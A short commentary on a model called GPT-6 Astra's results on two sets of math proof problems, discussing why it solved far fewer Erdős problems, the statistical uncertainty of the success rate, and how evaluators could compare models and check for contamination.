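GPT-6 Astra solved 70% of the First Proof problems but only 3% of the Erdős problems, even though it had a much larger budget for each Erdős problem. Writing proofs in Lean adds some difficulty, but the main reason is probably that every First Proof problem had a known proof of at most 12 pages, while the Erdős problems may have no short proof. Mathematicians have also failed to solve the Erdős problems, so a model's failure on one is weak evidence that it can't infer.

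Two successes out of 68 are consistent with a true rate from about 0.4% to 10%, so a small improvement in a newer model would be hard to detect. To compare models, the evaluators would have to keep the list unchanged and give each new model the same budget. They would also need a separate score for the problems that were still open when each model's training ended.

Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that fixing a list doesn't rule out contamination, so each success still needs a novelty check.
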